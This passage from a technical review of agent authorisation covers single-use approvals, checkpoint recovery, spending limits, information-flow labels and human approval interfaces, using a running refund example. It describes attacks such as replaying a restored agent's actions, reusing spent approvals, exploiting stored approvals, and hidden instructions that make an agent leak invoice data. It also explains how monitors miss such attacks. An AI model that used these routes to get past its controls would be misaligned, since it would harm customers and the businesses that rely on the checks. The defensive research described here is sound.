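The other two results don't show that AID-Guard could do without single use or the delivery fence, because the provider's controls stayed on throughout and could have compensated for the removal of either one.

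AID-Guard allows recovery only with providers that can block a cancelled request, so it is unclear how much its own fence adds. The saved fence may keep the shop's software from creating a successor too early, for example after a crash, but the removal test doesn't measure that benefit. A more informative test would remove the fence, let the provider's key expire, and then deliver the original request late. A similar test of the single-use protection would need to send the repeat request with a different key. Until somebody runs such tests, the case for the fence and the single-use protection rests on the proof and the simplified model.

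### Records that can't turn silence into proof

After each step, AID-Guard produces a signed record linked to the one before it:

approval → evaluation → bind → issue → capability → claim → capability used up → outcome → closure

An auditor can check the set of records in two ways. The public check tests whether the signatures are valid and the links complete, without revealing customers' details. Someone with access to the protected records can also replay the decision and compare the result with what AID-Guard recorded. For a set of records B that lacks something required, the rules are:

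MissingRequired(B) ⇒ Incomplete

MissingRequired(B) ⇏ NoEffect

The crossed arrow means "does not imply". An attacker who can alter ordinary log files might delete the receipt for Ruiz's $500 refund. If AID-Guard treated the missing receipt as proof that she had not been paid, the deletion would free the approval for a second refund. Under these rules, the auditor instead gets the answer "incomplete" and the reservation stays in place. Even a complete and valid set of records can't start a payment, because AID-Guard uses the checks only to describe what happened.

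Tong and colleagues tested the checking program on 26 sets of records. It accepted both valid sets, reported that all seven with something missing were incomplete, and rejected all 17 that they had altered. The full set for one action is about four kilobytes, and the public check takes about 42 milliseconds. Producing the set and replaying the decision take about 1.3 seconds each, but neither has to happen before the payment.

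The checks can't detect every false history. The approval database could omit its latest entries and supply an older set of records that is still consistent and correctly signed. An auditor might then find the refund still in progress when the database has already recorded the payment. To detect this, someone outside the shop would have to keep copies of the database's successive states for comparison, and the prototype doesn't include such a party.

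## Resuming an agent after a crash or a restored checkpoint

AID-Guard recovers from its own database, but the agent that proposed the refund has to restart too. Agent software often saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the agent's working state at one moment, and loads it after a crash. Users can also load an older checkpoint to undo a mistake or try another approach. Either way, the agent returns to an earlier state while the payment company's records stay unchanged.

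### What a checkpoint restores

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 checkpoint systems and tested five of them. The five differ in how much they save:

| What the checkpoint saves | Systems | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's messages, results so far and place in the workflow | LangGraph, CrewAI | Project files and running programs |
| Project files | Hermes, Cline | Running programs and files outside the project |
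| A whole virtual machine, including its memory | E2B | Anything stored outside the machine |

Restoring an agent's checkpoint does not restore the provider's state. Suppose LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, saves a checkpoint at 10:00, just after the manager approves Ruiz's refund. The payment company pays the refund at 10:01, and the agent crashes at 10:02 before saving its progress. The restored checkpoint shows the refund as approved but unpaid, so the agent pays it again.

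Wu and colleagues describe five ways a correctly restored checkpoint can lead to a bad result. They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run, and looked for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Example | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits part of the agent's state | The agent's notes return but its files don't | 67.2% |
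| The restored parts come from different moments | A passed security check returns with the unchecked files | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | The agent uses a bank account that Ruiz has since closed | 11.4% |
| The agent makes a different choice the second time | It skips a test that failed before | 67.7% |
| The checkpoint predates an outside effect | A paid refund appears unpaid | 2.3% |

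The last failure matters most for payments. Its low rate is not reassuring, because most of the tasks used local files and simulated environments, which left few runs with an outside effect to repeat. The high rates may overstate the security risk, because Wu and colleagues counted a difference as relevant to security if it could change the task's outcome. But they also built attacks from 30 of the failures they found, and all 30 worked.

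Saving more of the agent's state solves only part of the problem. E2B's whole-machine snapshots avoided the first two failures completely but not the other three.

Changing the order of the steps doesn't help either. A crash between them can cause a second payment if the agent pays before saving its progress, or leave Ruiz unpaid if it saves "paid" first. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows in both orders and forced a failure between the two steps. Acting first went wrong in 90 workflows, and saving first went wrong in 93. Because the failures were forced, these figures don't measure how often a real crash would happen at that point.

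### Repeated actions and revived authority

Older recovery methods assume that a restarted program will send the same request again. LangChain's *durable execution*, in the LangGraph documentation, explains that resuming a workflow re-runs any task that had started but not finished. It advises developers to use idempotency keys or check for existing results. That works if the key survives the restart, but a language model may write the request again with a new reference number. Small rounding differences in the hardware can cause this even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

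*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) names two failures that follow from restoring an agent. In *action replay*, the agent repeats an earlier action but words the request differently, so the provider accepts it as new. In *authority resurrection*, restoring the agent brings back a single-use approval that it has already used. Someone who can restore the agent could then use that approval for a different action.

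They tested both with Claude Code, a programming agent, running on Qwen3-32B with simulated services. All 10 trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate transaction, compared with none of the 10 without a restore. When the service checked only the approval's signature, it accepted a spent approval in both attempts. When it also kept a list of spent approvals, it rejected every attempt to reuse one. The tests were small and used deliberately vulnerable setups, but the comparisons isolate the causes.

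Keeping the record of spent approvals outside anything the agent can rewind prevents a restored agent from reusing them. CapLease's ledger does this, which is why no spent approval became usable again in its kill-and-restart tests. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) applies the same principle to replacing an agent with an earlier version of itself. The earlier version needs fresh authorisation, and the replacement does not restore spent budgets.

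*Matoi* (2026) covers a subtler case, in which a permission is lost and then regained. Its authority record has a version number that rises with every change, including a reactivation. If the manager loses permission to make refunds and later regains it, the number might go from 41 to 42 and then 43. A restored agent that relies on version 41 can't simply continue, because the record has changed since then.

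### The replay-or-fork rule

ACRFence is also the name of the defence that Zheng and colleagues propose against both failures. It would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call, including the arguments and the branch of work it belonged to. After a restore, it would compare each new call with the log:

| The new call | What ACRFence would do |
|---|---|
| Has the same meaning as a logged call | Return the recorded result without acting again (*replay*) |
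| Differs in meaning, such as a new recipient | Block it, show the earlier log entry and require an explicit new branch (*fork*) |
| Reuses a spent approval | Tell the agent before it attempts the call |

If the agent requested Ruiz's refund again with a new reference number, it would receive the original receipt. It would have to open a new branch before requesting $600 or naming another customer. People can still use checkpoints to explore alternatives under this rule.

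ACRFence would use a second language model to decide whether two calls mean the same thing. The model would have to distinguish details that naturally vary, such as timestamps, from those that express intent, such as the amount. Zheng and colleagues chose a model so that, unlike with CapLease, nobody has to write rules for each tool. They implemented the attacks but not ACRFence, so nobody has measured how often the model would judge wrongly. They acknowledge that an attacker might deceive it.

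Mistakes in either direction could do harm. If the model treats a second, deliberate refund as a repeat, Ruiz doesn't get the money and the agent receives an old receipt. If it treats a repeat as different, the only remaining barrier is the need to open a branch, and the proposal doesn't specify who may open one. A compromised agent should not be able to do so alone. The warning about spent approvals wouldn't stop such an agent, so the authorisation layer would still have to reject those approvals. When a reply was lost, the log may contain no result to return.

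*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives some evidence of how hard it is to recognise a repeat. It studied agents whose code failed partway through a task in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The failures were ordinary programming errors, not restored checkpoints, but as after a restore, the agents rewrote their code and ran it again. Of 143 confirmed cases, 30 led to a harmful recovery, or about 25% (95% interval 16% to 34%) when weighted to represent the full set of recorded runs. Twenty of the 30 involved duplicates, and the others deleted data or made a wrong change for the first time.

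Asking the agent to label its own operations made no detectable difference in a pilot of 17 cases, because the model gave the same operation a new label. Comparing the contents of calls would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strict the comparison was. However, in 30 cases it would also have matched changes that the task required. For example, after the shop rejected an order and the agent emptied the cart, the agent had to add the same product again.

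The contents of a call therefore don't always show whether a repeat is wanted. CapLease avoids this problem for approved actions by linking each use to the manager's click.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) suggests avoiding the comparison. The system would log every model output and tool response, then reuse them after a failure so that the agent would not write its requests again. This is also a proposal, not a working system.

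### A contract for resuming

Developers also need to know what their framework guarantees when it resumes a workflow. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) sets out six properties that they could test. An *interrupt* here is a pause for outside input, such as the manager's approval.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | Work continues from the last saved state |
| Effect exactly-once | No effect happens twice on the same branch |
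| Fork determinism | A different answer on a deliberate new branch takes effect there |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework rejects malformed state instead of saving it |
| Consume-once | One answer uses up an interrupt, and stray repeats do nothing |
| Recovery determinism | Identical saved records lead to identical decisions about what to repeat |

A framework that never resumed anything would satisfy all six, so Khan adds a requirement that work eventually finishes.

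He also requires a way to mark a message as either a retry or a fork, and proves that the contract can't work without one. Suppose the manager has answered "yes" and a second "yes" arrives. It could be a network duplicate, which should do nothing, or a deliberate request to run the step again on a new branch. If the message is identical in both cases, a deterministic program handles one case wrongly, and a program that chooses at random handles at least one case wrongly at least half the time. ACRFence's explicit branch provides the mark that tells them apart.

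Khan wrote the contract in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough that a program can check every state they can reach. This check covered 7.4 million states of a ten-task workflow and found no violation of the contract. A machine-checked proof then extended the result to workflows of any size the description allows. Both results apply to an idealised model of resuming, not to any product.

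Khan tested specific releases of five frameworks by running scripted workflows without a language model, and recorded the workflows' effects separately from each framework's own state.

| Framework | Main findings |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Did not repeat finished work after an interrupt, but did after a crash. Ignored a different answer given at the same checkpoint, and saved malformed state without warning |
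| CrewAI | Repeated finished work after restoring a checkpoint, although its documentation says it won't |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Passed with one way of pausing. With another, it repeated earlier work, as its documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step, so it repeated nothing |
| AutoGen AgentChat | Repeated nothing after a restore and rejected malformed state. Khan tested fewer of its features |

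CrewAI's failure would be hard to notice. After the restore, its internal counter had the value expected if each step had run once, but the separate record showed that the first step had run twice. If that step had paid Ruiz, Ruiz would have been paid twice, and the workflow's own state would have looked correct.

LangGraph also let one approval trigger several actions when several processes resumed the same workflow at once. With 16 processes, the approved action happened 16 times in each of 10 trials, with either of two databases. LangGraph did not permanently record that the approval had been used until the approved step finished, so a slower step left more time for other processes to use the same approval.

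Khan built a repair called REMIT. An early version checked for a second use of the approval when LangGraph saved the answer, but rejected the extra process only after it had acted. The working version claims the approval in the shared database when LangGraph loads the paused workflow, before anything runs. With two processes competing, the action happened only once in each of 10 trials on each database. Developers must turn this protection on themselves, because inspecting a paused workflow can also use up the claim.

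These tests are good evidence about the releases and features Khan examined. They don't show how often the failures occur in practice, and later releases may behave differently. The same person designed the contract, the tests and the repair.

### Preventing a repeat without learning the outcome

A resumed system can avoid repeating a payment and still not know whether the original payment went through. Song Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this by removing parts of an agent system one at a time. In 200 trials with crashes or replayed requests, the full system never repeated an effect, while each of three simpler versions did so 117 times.

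Removing only the reconciliation step caused no duplicates, because the target still recognised repeated requests. But without that step, the system could not establish what had happened in any of the 100 trials where it crashed just after the action, whereas the full system resolved all 100. The full system ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version, and it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when faults prevented it from saving its evidence. The trials reused model responses from only 24 cases and ran on a target that Xu had built, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

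### Four ways to resume the same refund

Marla and Bhatnagar compared four recovery policies in 336 *histories*. Each history is a scripted sequence of events around one refund that the provider should pay at most once. They ran the same histories on LangGraph and on Temporal, a platform that saves a workflow's progress and retries unfinished steps. On LangGraph, they stopped the workflow with a forced error and loaded the checkpoint in a new process. On Temporal, they killed the worker before it could confirm its step, and another process took over.

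The histories combined 14 schedules with three types of provider. Some schedules changed the refund's details or withdrew permission before the first request. Others lost the reply, delayed the payment until after an empty lookup, let the idempotency key expire, or stopped the worker while it was closing the record. One type of provider recognised repeated keys for a limited time, another offered lookups but did not recognise repeats, and the third did neither. A separate program scored each history against a record of payments that the recovering software couldn't access.

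Each policy therefore faced 42 histories on each host. The results were identical on both:

| Policy | What it does after an interruption | Passed | Completed correctly | Correctly refused | Left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached retry | Sends again with a new key, relying on the earlier permission | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Revalidation | Checks current permission, then sends again with a new key | 36 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
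| Stable-key retry | Sends again with the original key | 31 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Ledger reconciliation | Looks for the earlier result and never sends again | 42 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

Cached retry paid twice in 12 histories and reported success in all of them. It did not check whether the manager still had permission, and it gave the provider no way to recognise the repeated request.

Revalidation stopped the retries made after the manager had lost permission, leaving those six refunds open. The other six failures happened while she still had permission. The check correctly found that she could issue each refund, but it could not show that the provider had already paid it.

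Stable-key retry exceeded the limit in nine histories, where the provider did not recognise keys or no longer stored the key. It also sent six repeats after permission had ended. In total, 11 histories failed, some with both faults. The six repeats count as faults only because the study requires current permission for every new attempt. CapLease allows such repeats once a worker has prepared the refund.

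Ledger reconciliation passed in every history, which means that the software behaved safely but doesn't show that Ruiz was paid. The outcomes of six refunds stayed unknown, and their reservations stayed in place. Three involved providers that offered no evidence after the reply was lost or the key had expired. In the other three, the original payment was still pending.

Whether the software could resolve a refund after an interruption depended on the provider's features and on whether it had already saved the provider's confirmation. If it had, it could close the record without contacting the provider again, even when the provider offered no lookup. If the confirmation never arrived and the provider offered no lookup, the refund stayed unresolved. An authorisation layer should therefore save a confirmation durably as soon as it arrives.

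Marla and Bhatnagar also tested recovery code from InfinityOS, a commercial agent platform made by their employer, against simulated storage. The code never sent a second request in any of the six cases. It determined the outcome in five and left it unknown in one, where the reply was lost and the provider offered no way to look up the outcome.

The perfect score for ledger reconciliation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the policies, the simulated provider and the checker all came from one project and could share a mistaken assumption. The agreement between LangGraph and Temporal is unsurprising, because both ran the same recovery logic, and it is little evidence of how either platform behaves by default. The study used no language model or real provider, and its execution code isn't public. Its explanation of the failures is more useful than the scores, because anyone can check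 it by following the steps.

### Three questions before sending anything

Marla and Bhatnagar conclude that a resumed workflow has to settle three questions:

1. Is a new request authorised now?
2. Can the earlier request still take effect?
3. Is there saved evidence that settles what happened to it?

Revalidation shows only whether the manager still has permission. A stable idempotency key makes resending a request less dangerous while the provider honours the key, but it doesn't show whether the permission still holds. A checkpoint helps establish whether the earlier request succeeded only if it contains the provider's confirmation.

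For Ruiz's refund, the answers lead to different actions:

| What the shop can establish | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A saved receipt shows that the payment went through | Close the record, even if the manager has since lost permission |
| There is no receipt, and the earlier request may still pay | Keep the reservation and continue investigating without sending a replacement |
| The earlier request has not paid and can no longer do so | Send one replacement, but only if the refund is still authorised |

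The last row requires something like AID-Guard's certified no-effect recovery. A restored checkpoint that shows the refund as unpaid isn't enough.

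## What approving actions one at a time does not cover

The shop can still lose money even if every protection so far works, so that each refund matches its approval, each approval leads to at most one payment, and neither a crash nor a lost reply causes a second payment. This is because the protections cover each action from its proposal to its outcome, but not the series of actions it belongs to. This report uses the non-standard term *episodic authorisation* for authorising each action separately in this way.

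Say the shop's owner wants to give any one customer at most $1,000 in goodwill refunds a month, but nobody enters that limit in the system. Over the month the agent proposes ten refunds of $500 to Ruiz, each with a plausible complaint attached, and whichever manager is on duty approves it. The ten approvals lead to ten reservations, r₁ to r₁₀. AID-Guard's guarantee that |E(r)| ≤ 1 holds for every one of them, so:

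total paid = $500 × (|E(r₁)| + … + |E(r₁₀)|) ≤ $5,000

Ruiz can receive five times what the owner intended, even though no approval has been used for more than one payment. CapLease, by Xu and colleagues, would allow the same total because it gives each of the ten confirmations its own budget.

### A limit that several approvals share

The shop needs one more record, which all the approvals share. Before it reserves a refund of amount x, the layer checks that:

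paid + reserved + x ≤ limit

| Refund | Already paid | Reserved, outcome unknown | Decision with a $1,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | $0 | Allow; the payment succeeds |
| Second | $500 | $0 | Allow; the reply gets lost |
| Third | $500 | $500 | Refuse |

The second refund counts against the limit while its outcome is unknown, so the limit may delay a refund that Ruiz deserves.

The layer has to check this limit and reserve the amount in one indivisible step, as it must for a budget shared by subagents. Otherwise, two agents could each be allowed to buy the one permitted item and end up buying two, as in an example from Zhou and Zhang.

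*Agent libOS* distinguishes this kind of reservation from a *preflight* check, which rejects an operation that can't fit within the budget but reserves nothing, so two agents can both pass it and together exceed the budget. The system also charges each operation to the agent that performs it and to every agent above it in the chain of delegation. Its budgets cover computing resources such as tool calls, but the same accounting would work for money.

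Budget arithmetic also needs care. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, a parent agent that delegates work to a child agent also transfers part of its budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $1,000 could transfer −$500 to a child and end up with $1,500. The next version fixed this.

All refunds under a shared limit have to go through one record, which may slow a busy shop. Somebody also has to choose what the limit covers. A limit for each customer misses fraud spread over ten customers, while a limit for the whole shop may stop genuine refunds on a day with unusually many. The total also leaves out payments made outside the guarded boundary. Even a well-chosen limit only caps the loss, since two fraudulent $500 refunds still fit within $1,000.

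### Permitted steps that combine into a forbidden one

Some combinations do harm that no running total can measure. An agent that may read confidential documents and may send external email can send the documents to a stranger without exceeding either permission. Muruaga therefore keeps a history of the session and a list X of forbidden combinations of action types. For a new action a and a history H, the rule is:

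Admit(a) only if no earlier action a′ in H forms a pair (a′, a) listed in X

The implementation also handles longer sequences. Subagents inherit the list and can add restrictions but not remove any.

To test the system without depending on a model's judgement, Muruaga inserted the attack's tool call just after the agent's first legitimate one. In AgentDojo's four domains, the system cut the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to zero. It also blocked all 544 data-stealing cases in InjecAgent, another benchmark. Forbidding combinations of actions doesn't help when a single permitted action does the damage, so a separate check tests whether each action fits the task the user declared. This check cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%.

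The check takes well under a millisecond, but agents' task completion rates fell by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings tested. The proof covers only the combinations that somebody has listed, and it requires the system to admit actions one at a time. It also assumes that the attacker can't operate across sessions, so an agent that reads a file in one session and emails it in another may escape the rule. Because the rule is based on types of action, it can't distinguish an email that contains the file from one that doesn't.

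### Reading and disclosure

The 12 dangerous calls that AID-Guard admitted in the natural-injection runs are a small example of the problem with reads. According to Tong and colleagues, each of the two models made three calls that listed the channels in a Slack workspace and three that read the messages in a channel. AID-Guard blocked the later steps of the attacks, but the calls still gave the messages to an agent that an attacker might control. If a looser manifest had also let that agent write a free-text email, it might have sent the messages out.

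Limiting the agent to one use doesn't help here, because one use is enough to leak a secret. The shop also can't undo a leak afterwards. If Ruiz returns a mistaken $500, both accounts show the right balance again, but a stranger who deletes a file of customers' addresses may still remember them or have passed them on.

An agent can also disclose more than necessary through its choice of plan. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent can prepare a report from approved records on a local computer, or it can retrieve a larger dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, so someone approving its steps one by one would find nothing excessive. Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing plans that do the job well enough and looking first for one that fits the permissions already granted.

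*Information-flow control* tracks data after the agent has read it, using labels that stay with the data as the agent uses it. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which restrict where data may go, from integrity labels, which limit the actions that untrusted data may influence. FIDES, an earlier system, combines the labels of everything the planner has read and checks each tool call against the combined label.

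One confidentiality policy, in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), lets the agent send data only if every recipient may read it:

recipients ⊆ readers(data)

When the agent combines several sources, the result is open only to people who may read all of them:

readers(result) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2) ∩ …

Suppose the agent reads Ruiz's complaint, which Ruiz and the staff may see, and then a supplier's price list, which only the staff may see. From then on, the system treats everything in the agent's context as staff-only. It will stop the agent from sending Ruiz the supplier's prices, even if someone has approved her as a recipient. It will also stop a harmless reply about her refund, because it can't tell whether the prices influenced the wording.

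Labels on an agent's context quickly become too restrictive in this way. CaMeL and FIDES reduce the problem by giving untrusted material to a second model, so the planner never reads it directly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists remaining difficulties. Agents sometimes have good reason to release part of a confidential source, and it is unclear which parts of a context should have separate labels when a model mixes them all.

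A person can also authorise an exception. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), the system updates the labels when data is read, and allows data to be written or shared only if the destination passes a check. If the person the data concerns consents, the system can approve a particular recipient for particular records. This would let the reply to Ruiz go out, but the protection would again depend on a person judging a single request correctly.

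### Approvals that outlive their task

Many coding agents can remember a user's approval so they don't have to ask again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied eight of these products in *When Consent Outlives Context*. They use the term *residual authority* for permission that remains usable after the circumstances that justified it have gone. Four of the products stored approvals that later actions could reuse.

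They measure the effect as *conditional history exposure*:

CHE(h) = Pr[action allowed after h earlier tasks | action not allowed without them]

Suppose 20 of 100 later actions never need approval. If 8 of the other 80 now go ahead without a new approval request because of approvals given in earlier tasks, the exposure is 8/80, or 0.10.

| Coding agent | What a stored approval covers | Exposure after 64 tasks |
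|---|---|---|
| Goose | Any use of the same tool | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI | Any command with the same root | 0.84 |
| Codex | Commands that begin with the same words | 0.12 |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 0.11 |

Goose reached 1.00 after one task, while Gemini CLI started at 0.12 and reached 0.44 after two tasks. These figures show how often the user is no longer asked to approve an action. They are not attack rates, because the later actions came from ordinary programming tasks.

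To measure the danger, Zhang and colleagues ran 508 AgentDojo attacks on six models. Without stored approvals, no attack succeeded. With approvals from 64 harmless tasks, the success rate for the most vulnerable model under each matching rule was:

| What a stored approval covers | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A whole tool | 35.1% |
| A limited set of resources | 11.6% |
| One exact resource | 3.9% |
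| The current task only | 0% |

Stored approvals let more of the models' attempted harmful actions through, but the models didn't attempt more of them as approvals accumulated. Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 5 rarely attempted harmful actions, so almost none got through at any point. In live tests of Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose on 55 tasks, stored approvals raised attack success by an average of 24.9 percentage points.

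Even exact matching leaves some risk, because a command can stay the same while the files or programs it relies on change. Restricting each approval to its task removed the extra risk in the AgentDojo tests, but the agent then has to ask again in every new task, which people store approvals to avoid.

AID-Guard's single-use approvals leave much less unused authority behind. But an approval that is never used can still remain valid, as can the remaining uses of one that allows several, so approvals need an expiry time as well as a limit on the number of uses.

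PORTICO, the system in Santos-Grueiro's *Lingering Authority* (2026), ends permissions even sooner, during the task. It starts a coding agent with a few permissions from a written contract. The agent can request others that the contract provides for, and PORTICO withdraws them after a trusted event, such as a successful test that PORTICO itself ran. The agent's statement that it has finished doesn't count as a trusted event. In the shop, an agent correcting Ruiz's address might lose access to her record as soon as it saved the correction.

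Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten tasks. When the agent later tried to reuse a permission, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. The test confirms that the withdrawal works but doesn't measure how often an agent would misuse a leftover permission.

The tighter control made the agent less useful. In one set of coding tasks, it finished 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 of 185 with a fixed list of permissions. Every run with PORTICO stayed within the task's scope, compared with 92% of runs with the fixed list. In another set, on real software projects, the agent completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions never ended. Some permissions ended too early, and sometimes the agent didn't ask for a new one. PORTICO also can't make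 a model forget a file it has already read.

### What the layer must remember about delegation

Ending a permission is harder when agents have passed permissions to one another. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, give the example of an agent that has scheduled a data export just before the organisation withdraws its grant to the agent's manager, which is another agent. Whether the export may proceed depends on how the permission arose:

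| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation grants permission to Agent 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 1 passes it to Agent 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Organisation also grants it directly to Agent 2 | No | Yes |
| May Agent 2 export now? | Yes | Yes |
| May it export after Agent 1 loses its grant? | No | Yes |

A layer that records only who may export now would store the same thing for both histories and so get one of them wrong. Choi and colleagues give an exact rule for what the layer must store. Two histories may share a stored state only if every future sequence of grants, withdrawals and uses would be valid after both or after neither.

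They then work out how much storage this takes. Suppose N agents receive one permission through a chain that starts with the organisation. The organisation or any agent in the chain may also have made direct grants that skip somebody, and there are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts of this kind. The chain already connects everyone, so the shortcuts change nothing today. Each one matters once the other grants to the same agent have gone. The layer must therefore distinguish at least:

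2^(N(N−1)/2) states

That requires N(N − 1)/2 bits. The two-agent example needs one bit, ten agents need 45, and a thousand need about 62 kilobytes. The number of possible states is enormous, but storing one of them takes little space. Allowing each agent only one source of permission would reduce the storage further, but it would rule out the independent grant that keeps Agent 2 working in history B.

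The greater danger is that summarising the history loses a detail that matters later. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 pairs of histories that needed opposite answers. With the full histories, it answered both correctly in 30 of 32 pairs. With 256-token summaries, it did so for none, because the two summaries in each pair were identical.

Two open models, Qwen and Gemma, also kept poor records when they had to update their own notes as events arrived. Qwen answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly from its notes and 94 from an exact ledger, while Gemma answered 61 from its notes and 88 from the ledger. A trusted ledger outside the model is therefore safer. In a separate test, a gate that checked such a ledger blocked all eight of Qwen's unauthorised attempts, but it did not improve Qwen's decisions, so the agent could keep making requests that the gate had to refuse. The storage results apply only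 to the delegation rules studied, and more complicated rules could require more information.

### When the agent changes after approval

AID-Guard doesn't trust the agent, so replacing the agent's model makes little difference to one exact $500 refund. It matters more if the manager has let the agent handle complaints for a month because she has seen it work well. During that month, it may no longer be the agent she judged. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, list six kinds of change that can make such a grant out of date:

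| Kind of change | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Control | A new model or new instructions |
| Capability | A new payment tool |
| Delegation | A new subagent takes over some complaints |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from drafting replies to issuing refunds |
| Trust | A sentence from a complaint becomes a saved rule |
| Enforcement | Somebody relaxes the approval policy |

They propose fixing two things when the manager makes the grant. A *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change that the grant can survive, and any other change suspends it. An *effect ceiling*, B, is the set of effects that the grant can never exceed. The agent's active authority at time t is then:

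P(t) = proposed authority ∩ B

The system can reduce this authority at any time and can increase it on specified evidence, but only up to B. Suppose B caps each refund at $1,000 and the agent starts with a $200 limit. A good record might raise that limit to $1,000, but no higher. A good record doesn't show that the agent can resist manipulation, and a compromised agent might produce one to gain more authority.

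The safety argument is a chain:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ P(t) ⊆ B

Approving actions one at a time assumes that the system checks every route to an effect, that subagents stay under a ceiling set by the user, and that the agent can't alter the monitor. It also assumes that each tool does no more than its request indicates. Zhou and Zhang describe how a tool could start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. They suggest written descriptions of what each tool can do, but someone has to update these whenever a tool changes.

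Zhang and Zhang have not yet tested their design. Nobody has measured how often a narrow envelope would suspend a grant after a harmless update, or how often a wide one would leave a grant active after a dangerous change.

### Mistaken approvals

All of these mechanisms enforce what somebody has written or approved, even when it is wrong. If the manager signs a manifest for $5,000 when she meant $500, AID-Guard will protect the $5,000 refund from tampering and pay it at most once. PORTICO likewise enforces any mistake in its contract.

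A clear display of the amount and recipient may help her catch that error, but it won't help if the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads it to copy raw invoice rows into a file. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and tool are acceptable and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine on its own.

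Their interface shows the user's original restriction and the exact action, followed by a sentence explaining that the attachment came from the raw rows. Behind it, a monitor records where each file came from. If the agent makes file z′ from z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits all their origins:

origins(z′) ⊇ origins(z₁) ∪ … ∪ origins(zₖ)

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each of them one of four interfaces. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

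| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the evidence for the new arrangement is weaker. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new arrangement than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. Even with the best interface, they approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests overall, and each decision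 took about twice as long as with a short description.

In a separate test without people, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. When it blocked actions itself, the share of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work. It also blocked actions when it lacked the evidence to judge them. This is a good case for automatic blocking alongside human review, especially since reviewers get no warning about violations the monitor misses. But the monitor can only check actions against the restriction the user stated, so if the user forgot to say "summary totals only", sending the raw rows would not count as a violation.

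### Batches and attempts to undo

AID-Guard's guarantee covers effects that the provider makes in one indivisible step. If a batch doesn't meet that condition, Tong and colleagues require the layer to split it into separate transactions or reject it. If four refunds shared one reservation and only two went through, the layer couldn't record the batch as either paid or without effect. Splitting the batch gives each refund its own outcome, but it doesn't make all four succeed or fail together. In an exchange, for example, the shop refunds one item and charges for another. If the charge fails after the refund has gone through, the shop has not been paid for the new item, even though each action was within its approval.

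A common remedy is a *saga*, which pairs each step with a *compensating action* that undoes its effect. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) points out that a saga is weaker than an all-or-nothing transaction, because others can see and act on an effect before the system undoes it, and some effects, such as a sent email, cannot be undone.

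Suppose a billing error charges Ruiz $500 twice and the shop refunds one charge an hour later. The refund returns the $500, but if her rent was due during that hour, the payment may have failed and her bank may have added a fee. The shop's approval for one charge still produced two, and the refund is a third effect that does not restore the at-most-once guarantee.

The refund also needs its own approval and reservation, like any other payment. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM, an earlier system, for relying on a language model to find the right compensating action and the details it needs, since the model can invent either. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. For example, one agent might try to withdraw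 store credit that another has already used for Ruiz's next order.

A safer approach is to hold the outside effects back until the system has checked the whole task. *Cordon* (2026) uses this rule for a task T:

Commit(T) ⇒ Valid(T) ∧ effects still held back ∧ local changes recoverable

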